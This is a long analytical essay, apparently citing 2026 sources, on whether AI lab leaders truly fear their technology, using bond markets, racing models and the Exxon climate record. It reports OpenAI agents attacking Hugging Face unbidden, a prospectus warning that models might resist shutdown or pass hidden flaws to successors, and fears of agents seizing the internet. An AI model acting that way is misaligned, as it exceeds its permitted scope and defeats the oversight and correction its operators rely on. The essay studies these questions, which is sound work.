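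Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that when AI companies talk up the risks of their technology, they distract lawmakers from harms it is already doing, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and make themselves look like the only people able to control what they have built. He compares the labs with American cigarette companies, whose executives decided in 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, although those companies, like the nuclear industry, played down their risks. His best example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning that lab heads had signed that May and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. That sequence fits his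 theory, but it doesn't show that the warning changed her mind about the Act, since companies and governments were lobbying against it anyway.

If large labs wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors more, we would expect them to back binding safety laws. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, as Obsolete points out. Their opposition is evidence against that motive, but it isn't evidence that they fear AI, since an unworried company would also have opposed the bill.

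Defenders of the labs reply that the warnings came before the revenue. Altman wrote in February 2015, almost a year before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as the company grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. If fear sold AI, he should have warned more once he had a product to sell. This is a good argument against the theory that the warnings sell products, but a weaker one against the theory that they raise money. OpenAI had no revenue in 2015, but it needed donors and researchers, and a threat to humanity gave them a good reason to join.

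*Obsolete* adds that the richest technology companies mostly play down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, called fears of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping he would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one executive privately thought that talk of doom was bad for business. But Amazon and Facebook already had other products and plenty of cash, and a start-up that must raise billions on the promise of future technology could reasonably judge its interests differently.

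The newsletter also quotes an employee of a leading lab who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings and found that the concern was usually genuine. This is the report of one unnamed person, who may want to defend colleagues. People who work at a lab also have reason to tell each other that their work matters. Still, marketing doesn't explain why they would keep up the warnings when no customer or investor is listening.

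Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence that the company believes AI is dangerous, since careless statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The risk section has more than four times as many words as the one Facebook published when it went public, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But the length mostly reflects how careful the lawyers were. Investors can sue over an omitted risk, so a lawyer would list extinction whether or not the executives believed in it.

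The wording of Anthropic's prospectus is more useful evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" because it wants to sound like a normal business. If Anthropic thought that talk of doom attracted investors, the prospectus was the place to use it. The founders do link power to danger in their letter to shareholders, though, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good."

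If the warnings are mainly marketing, lab heads should give them most often to investors and customers, and should sound relaxed in internal messages. If the warnings are sincere, lab heads should sound at least as worried in those messages as in their speeches. The details of the warnings matter too. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, thought that OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face didn't look like a packaged advertisement, because it made the company seem unable to control its own products.

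Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could also measure whether the price rises more after its executives give a new warning than on ordinary days. If it did, the warnings would be profitable, though the executives might still believe them. If the price fell, each new warning would be a costly signal.

### What interest rates can and can't show

Investors also bet on their beliefs about AI, with far more money than any lab has. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher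 rates.

In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + x + γg

where ρ is how impatient people are, x is the chance of extinction each year, g is how fast their consumption grows, and γ is how much they dislike having plenty at one time and little at another. Economists often set γ at about 2. One more percentage point of growth then adds two points to the interest rate, and so does an extra 2% annual chance of extinction. A trader who saw the rate jump by two points couldn't tell whether the market was expecting a boom or the end of the world.

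Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with inflation forecasts from 89 countries and data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. For the extinction half, they rely mainly on theory and on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a 2023 forum post, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. They explain that share prices are harder to interpret because a boom could raise or lower them, while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

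Both the growth and extinction halves of the interest-rate argument have drawn objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new kinds of goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, money will still be valuable to them when they are rich, so they have reason to save. As for extinction, few people are likely to borrow heavily because they expect it, since they would have to repay if they were wrong. A low rate could also mean that investors see some chance of a boom and some chance of a long stagnation, which have opposite effects on saving.

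*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In its model, each household's share of the AI workforce depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households compete to build wealth before then, which pushes interest rates up substantially in advance, even if no one fears extinction.

Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds, including inflation-linked ones, moved in the weeks around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. They then picked thousands of sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates.

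Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, that yields will rise if a new model makes people expect either more growth or more danger. Andrews and Farboodi also split the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus. The date when forecasters expected general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came from the releases where the date moved earlier.

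| Releases | Probability of a result this extreme by chance, 15 trading days either side | The same, 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.7% | 4% |
| The 13 that moved it later | 98% | 74% |

These figures account for the economists having tested many bonds. A second test, which shifts the bond data forwards and backwards relative to the release dates, gave weaker results in the same direction. The sample is small, and the releases came so close together in 2025 that their windows overlap. One pair of models came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. Dropping any one, two or three dates does not change the direction of the pattern around the 17 releases, but dropping some combinations makes it statistically insignificant.

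In the simple theory, yields fall when people expect less growth or see less chance that money will become worthless. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. The second number is twice the first because they assume that yields move two points for each point of expected growth (γ = 2). They count both a disaster that kills everyone and such abundance that nobody needs money as extreme outcomes, so even the second number wouldn't isolate fear of disaster. A changed chance of an extreme outcome also can't be the only cause of the yield changes. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability can't alter their relative price, but that price did move for bonds of about nine years or longer.

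Other economists think that yields fell for different reasons. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and their co-author argue that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If that were why yields fell, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong movement in it. In a later paper, Maresca suggests that AI may make shareholders richer and leave the people who buy safe bonds poorer, so that they save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that the gains go to wealthy households, who save much of what they get.

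*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose when they released models that anyone could download. If investors had treated every release simply as news about how capable AI was becoming, yields would probably have moved in the same direction after both kinds.

I therefore take the bond evidence as a sign that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, which is a belief about its power. It doesn't show how much they fear a catastrophe, or what the people running the labs believe.

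### Conduct that pays only if AI is dangerous

Evidence that an actor believes AI is dangerous has to come from actions that would waste money if AI were powerful but harmless. Which actions qualify depends on what the actor fears. A lab may fear the misuse or loss of control that experts usually warn about, or it may fear that a careless or hostile rival will build powerful AI first.

A lab that refuses to help a customer design a pathogen avoids lawsuits and scandal, so an unworried lab would refuse too. A lab reveals more when it turns away customers who almost certainly mean no harm, for example by blocking so much virology that vaccine researchers go elsewhere. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to let only a few vetted companies use Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, might be an example, although a Straits Times columnist saw it as publicity.

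Actions that suggest fear of losing control are harder to tell apart from ordinary business decisions, because customers also want AI that does what they ask. Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, and that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab that took these risks seriously could keep people in charge of research that AI could do faster, or give up a more capable model because its reasoning was harder to monitor. Either step would hurt sales and bring no benefit if control was never in doubt. Anthropic's stated plan is the opposite. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that self-improving AI is the core of the business and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

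That plan makes more sense if the company is afraid of those rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing self-improvement would be good, but that it could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Someone who fears misuse can likewise see getting the technology before dangerous people do as a precaution. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said that AI could kill a great many people, and he also wants the United States to beat China to the most advanced systems.

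A lab that thinks like this counts a data centre as safety spending, so its accounts will look like those of a lab that only wants to win the market. An opinion column in Mint criticises Amodei for not explaining why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would be any safer if it happened at Anthropic. One way to test a lab's motive is to see how it treats a more careful rival. If it fears only careless developers, it should be content to see that rival pull ahead, and it should share its safety methods with everyone for free. A lab that mainly wants to win would try to overtake the careful rival as well.

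## Does racing to build powerful AI show that a developer thinks it is safe?

A frontier lab controls only part of the danger from AI, because its rivals will keep building if it stops, and it expects to gain enormously if nothing goes wrong. Its leaders could therefore keep building even if they believed AI might kill everyone. Many people infer from the continued building that the leaders don't believe this. That inference works when one person controls the whole danger, as with someone who turns off his boiler because he thinks there is a 15% chance it will explode.

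In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, Anthropic's continued work shows that he thinks safe AI is possible, but not that he thinks it is likely.

### Why a worried developer might keep building

A developer that worries about AI may still race because it thinks somebody else will build the technology anyway. Musk has indicated that this is why he takes part, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, but even they estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese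 company caught up. The value of those six months depends on what researchers could do with them. The argument is also weaker for a leading lab than for a trailing one, because a leader that stops delays the most advanced models by the length of its lead, while a trailing lab that quits changes very little.

The developer may also think that the world is safer with a careful lab near the front. Amodei calls his version of this idea the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can copy them, and it uses its reputation to compete for staff. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He denies that his plan is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that the race to the top works better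 for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to lead, and that it could set a good example from second place.

Another reason to build is that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the safety problems of AI agents with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. OpenAI's similar policy is to release each model, learn from its problems and then build the next. A psychologist writing in the Indian magazine Down To Earth compares this to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. The argument justifies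 building a model to study, but not training a more capable one before the study is finished. Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so he has less need of new ones for research, and he has concluded that labs should slow down.

The potential gains are also vast. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Someone who thinks this way sees harm in every year of delay, even if he also thinks the danger is grave.

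A less flattering reason is that most of the loss would fall on other people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. If we apply that roughly to all 340 million Americans, one extra percentage point of extinction risk costs them $34 trillion. It costs the shareholders of a $2 trillion company $20 billion, so shareholders who thought only about their shares would accept the risk for any profit above that. The executives would die with everyone else, which gives them a personal reason for caution beyond the company's finances.

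### A lab that races because it is worried

The first two reasons can combine, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if its rival leads the field and 15% if the lab does, because it would be more careful. If it enters the race, it has a 40% chance of leading. The total risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20%, or 18%, down from 20% if it stays out. Fear of catastrophe can therefore be a reason to race.

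That calculation leaves out how another competitor affects everyone's speed. If the lab's entry makes all the others hurry and adds three percentage points to the risk no matter who leads, the total risk rises to 21%.

| What the lab does | Risk if it leads | Risk if its rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Enters without speeding up the race | 15% | 20% | 18% |
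| Enters and speeds up the race | 18% | 23% | 21% |

By entering, the lab now makes the world more dangerous unless its chance of leading is above 60%. People can easily get this calculation wrong in their own favour. If two labs each believe they are five percentage points safer than the other, both will enter, and at least one of them is mistaken. A lab might also see that the true figure is 21% and enter anyway for the money.

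A lab that puts the risk at 0.5% whoever leads would also race if it expected to make a fortune. Suppose an observer thinks that 85% of worried labs and 95% of unworried ones would race. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so if she initially put the probability that a lab was worried at 30%, seeing it race should lower her estimate only to 28%.

Observers also see only the people who chose to build. Someone equally frightened who worked out that the total risk would be 21% may never have founded a lab. The heads of frontier labs are therefore mostly people who think the risk is small, believe their own influence reduces it, or want the gains badly enough to accept it. The fact that they are racing doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

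### A race in which everybody knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, 2013) uses a model with only a few quantities to work out what happens when every competitor knows exactly how dangerous its own project is.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

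Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, even itself. They all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The team gains εse/μ. In return it is ε more likely to cause a disaster in the races that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

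se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ, the weight of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, is at least en, the teams' enmity times their number, no team gains by cutting safety and every team takes full precautions. But two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, so half of their races end in disaster. Neither team has underestimated the danger. Each would prefer both to be careful, but a team that is careful alone will probably lose.

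A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ, which is worth doing if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader's safety can therefore be at most Δ/e.

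With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its position can tell when taking a risk would help it win. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when capability matters much more than skimping on safety and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be one of the weak, reckless teams.

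In the model, a developer can race and skimp on safety while fully believing in the danger. But the results depend heavily on e. A lab that expected a disaster to kill everyone would presumably think a rival's success much better than that, so its e would be low. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, two teams run no risk if they know neither team's capability and a 10% risk if they know both. If each knows only its own, they still run a 39% risk, because their scores are so close together that a tiny cut in safety can change the winner. Under the model, then, there are two main explanations for a lab racing recklessly. Either it doesn't believe in the danger, or it thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI fits the second explanation.

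Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down. Amodei's idea of a race to the top implies otherwise. If careful labs attract better researchers and more customers, some precautions make a lab faster, and an observer can't treat those precautions as evidence that the lab fears a catastrophe.

### How much risk would a growth-seeking planner accept?

Even without rivals, a developer might accept a large risk because the potential benefits are so great. Jones asked how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare should accept for faster growth. In the simple version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. The planner chooses how many years to run it.

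The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. One more year of AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption but costs a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should continue as long as

(annual extinction risk) × (value of a year of life, in years of consumption) ≤ growth rate.

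At the start, 1% × 6 is less than 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on γ, the quantity from the interest-rate formula that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the value of a year of life rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years of AI, with about a one in three chance that humanity dies out on the way. When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and the value of life reaches ten after consumption has grown by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk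 is 2% instead of 1%, the planner shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the curvature, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

Jones then considered a single gamble. The planner either adopts the AI, with an immediate chance that everybody dies, or carries on with 2% growth. These are the highest risks that the planner should accept:

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
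|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%, because satisfaction has a ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, because years of life gained have the same value as years of life lost. If the planner discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9% in the infinite-wealth case, but rises to 91% with doubled lifespans.

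Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" would be far too high for a planner who valued only growth and had a risk aversion (γ) of 2. It would be barely acceptable to a planner who also expected AI to double lifespans. Amodei often talks about curing disease, so he could believe his own figure and still think that building AI is worth it. His 25% may also include outcomes short of extinction.

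Jones, however, compares using AI now with never using it. A worried lab could also wait until the risk is lower, and Jones acknowledges that his calculations leave this out. Suppose AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year. If its use were delayed by a year, about 0.5% of the population would die who would otherwise have lived. If we count only deaths, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". On those numbers, someone who hopes AI will save lives and puts the danger at 25% should be eager to wait, provided that rivals wait too. Jones's calculations also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his figures allow.

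His framework also contains the best argument for inferring that developers who race think AI is safe. People who are already rich have less to gain from growth, so they should be much less willing to risk their lives for it. For someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American, with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 699 years of consumption. That person should refuse 10% growth if it brings more than about a 0.014% annual risk of death. If lab heads, who are very rich, cared only about their own comfort and could stop the danger by stopping their own work, their racing would show that they think the danger is tiny. But they may want a longer life or a place in history, and they may think the danger would be just as great without them.

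### Offers to slow down if others do

A lab that races only because its rivals do should want them all to slow down together. Amodei called for such a slowdown on 12 September 2026, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face as a group, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is unusually easy to check, because people will be able to see by September 2027 whether such systems exist.

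Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on others, and Amodei noted that some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support. He also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wouldn't accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies.

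Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the evaluators, while Musk replied "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article). But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

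An offer to slow down if others do costs little when the others probably won't. In the two-lab example from the first section, a joint pause leaves the frightened lab 5 better off and the sceptical lab 13 worse off. Whether either lab should make the offer depends on how likely the rival is to accept:

| Chance that the rival accepts | Frightened lab's expected gain | Sceptical lab's expected loss |
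|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

If looking responsible is worth 0.5 to any lab, even a sceptical lab makes the offer when the chance of an agreement is 2%, so an observer learns almost nothing from it. At 30% the sceptical lab doesn't make the offer, so an offer is good evidence of worry. In September a worldwide agreement was unlikely, and its supporters in the labs knew what Trump thought of restraint. An agreement among a few American labs was more plausible because their leaders were already saying they wanted one. Endorsing that narrower agreement is therefore somewhat better evidence of belief than endorsing a deal with Beijing.

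The condition can also hide what the speaker wants. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason disappears if everyone pauses. Zvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he wouldn't, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully explain why Anthropic keeps going.

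An observer can learn more from whether a lab helps make the condition checkable. In the example, suppose a lab could raise the chance of an agreement from 2% to 30% by giving up 1 unit of payoff to help develop a reliable way to detect cheating. The frightened lab's expected gain from the agreement would rise by 1.4, more than the 1 it gives up, so it contributes. A sceptical lab that made the offer to improve its image has good reason not to contribute, because it might then have to keep its word.

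Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shows what such checks might involve. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors could enforce this because the most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would trace the chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored sites. A lab that wanted such an agreement could declare where its chips are now, or help develop chips that reveal whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, so admitting them belongs in this category if they get the access he promised. An unworried lab might still favour checks if it expected them to hurt a more secretive rival, and a worried one might resist them for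 fear of losing trade secrets.

Slowing down when ahead would also be good evidence that a lab takes the risk seriously. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose capability everyone knows can use its lead to be careful without losing the race. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and spends three of those months on safety, which lowers its own estimate of the risk from 15% to 12%. It still leads, so "someone else will build it anyway" is no longer a reason to refuse to slow down. A lab that put the risk at 0.5% could lower it by at most half a percentage point, and would probably rather have three more months of sales. A lab's refusal to slow down is much harder to interpret when it is level with its rivals or behind them.

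Anthropic has made a small unilateral move of this kind by committing to wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, these waits would delay that by only 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. That principle is compelling if a lone delay postpones the disaster. If rivals take the lead instead, the lab loses its influence and the world gains almost nothing. The two sides of the debate over stopping alone disagree mainly about which of these would happen.

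The gap between 14 days and 60 hints at what Amodei thinks. If he believed that waiting alone was useless, even 14 days would be pointless except as a demonstration, and he does call it an experiment. If he believed that waiting alone was as useful as waiting together, he would have little reason to stop at 14. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. But Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their sale price the week before, rose about 10% on the day he announced the wait and a delay to the next model's training, though one day's trading may reflect other news. If investors do reward such delays, an unworried lab would adopt them too. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. If it waited 60 days while its models were ahead, lost business as a result and was not legally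 required to wait, its decision would be hard to explain unless the company was worried.

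## What does climate change show about reading beliefs from conduct?

Climate change is a useful test of these methods because later evidence showed what some of the actors had believed. Journalists and historians have found oil companies' internal papers, and economists can study the prices of homes and financial contracts whose value depends on the climate. The oil companies played down the danger in public, whereas critics suspect AI labs of overstating it.

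### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

In 2015, reporters found memos in which Exxon scientists had warned executives since 1977 that burning fossil fuels could change the climate drastically. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the accuracy of forecasts by the company, which merged with Mobil in 1999. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote. Of these, seven memos and five papers contained 16 separate projections of global temperature that could be tested. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the rest from outside research.

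Supran and colleagues digitised the old graphs and compared each forecast with observed temperatures from its publication up to 2019. They looked at both the warming per decade and the warming per unit of extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. They used the second measure because a good climate model can give a bad forecast if its users misjudge how much fuel people will burn. A forecast passed if it matched the record within the margin of error.

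Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed the first test. Supran and colleagues therefore put the share of accurate projections at 63% to 83%. They also calculated a skill score, because a forecast with a wide error range passes more easily than a precise one. The score is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming.

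| | Company scientists' projections | Independent scientists' projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming forecast per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty | ± 21% | ± 16% |

The company's own models scored slightly higher than the average of all 16 projections, at 72% to 75%. In the early 1980s, its scientists estimated that the human effect on temperature would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that scientists had detected it.

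The company's leaders said something else in public. An Exxon employee wrote in a 1988 memo that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate forecasts rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2004 the company was still telling the public that nobody could objectively measure the human role in climate change, although none of the scientists' projections allowed for the possibility that humans would cause no warming.

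This is strong evidence about what the company's scientists believed and what they told managers. In 1977 one of them briefed Exxon's top management committee, and in 1982 the company circulated a report with its own warming forecast widely among managers. The evidence about what Raymond believed is weaker, because an executive can read a forecast and doubt it, especially if it threatens his business, though he can't honestly say that his own experts have no forecast.

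Exxon's research budget doesn't settle what the company believed either. In written testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a 1980 Exxon communications plan, according to which the research mattered to the company because governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels. A company could fund climate science because it feared regulation, whether or not it feared climate change itself, and an observer who had seen only the spending couldn't have told these motives apart.

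ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusion. It pointed to a case it won in New York in 2019, in which the judge found that the state's attorney general hadn't proved that the company misled investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, so it didn't settle whether the company's public doubts contradicted its own science. The company's better argument is that its scientists published their work, and five of the 12 documents were publicly available papers.

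Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral. They disclose in the paper that they have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to persuade investors to sell oil company shares. But the documents and temperature records are public, so a critic could redo the comparison.

### Platforms for a rising sea

Oil companies also acted on the forecasts when they designed offshore projects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015), Shell announced in 1989 that it was redesigning a $3 billion gas platform in the North Sea because global warming would raise sea levels. Its engineers raised the deck by a metre or two from the planned height of 30 metres above the water. In 1996 Mobil's engineers assumed that the sea off Nova Scotia would rise half a metre during the 25-year life of a gas project there. A year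 later, just before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions, Mobil bought newspaper advertisements saying that scientists "cannot predict with certainty" whether temperatures would rise.

The Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015) recounts how engineers at Exxon and its Canadian affiliate Imperial Oil were planning for a warmer climate in the Arctic while Exxon's board was telling a shareholder who wanted the company to cut emissions that the facts were "very unclear".

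The engineering alone doesn't prove that the companies believed in warming and lied about it. Suppose that raising a deck by a metre costs $15 million and would prevent half of the $1 billion in storm damage that rising seas might otherwise cause to the platform. The formula from the second section, p ≥ C/(eL), gives 15/(0.5 × 1,000), or 3%, so a company would raise the deck even if it thought the chance of the damage was only 3%.

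ExxonMobil's spokesman gave much the same defence in 2015, saying that companies routinely plan for risks both "likely and unlikely" and can consistently do so while speaking publicly about the limits of the science. William O'Keefe, who once chaired the industry's main lobbying group against climate rules, said its members never dismissed the possibility of more warming. I think this defence works for the Mobil advertisement, since a company can prepare for something it can't predict with certainty. It doesn't work for the group's 1995 mission statement, which suggested that warmer air might bring more snow and make a rise in sea levels less likely. Shell, by then a member, had already spent money on the assumption that the sea would rise.

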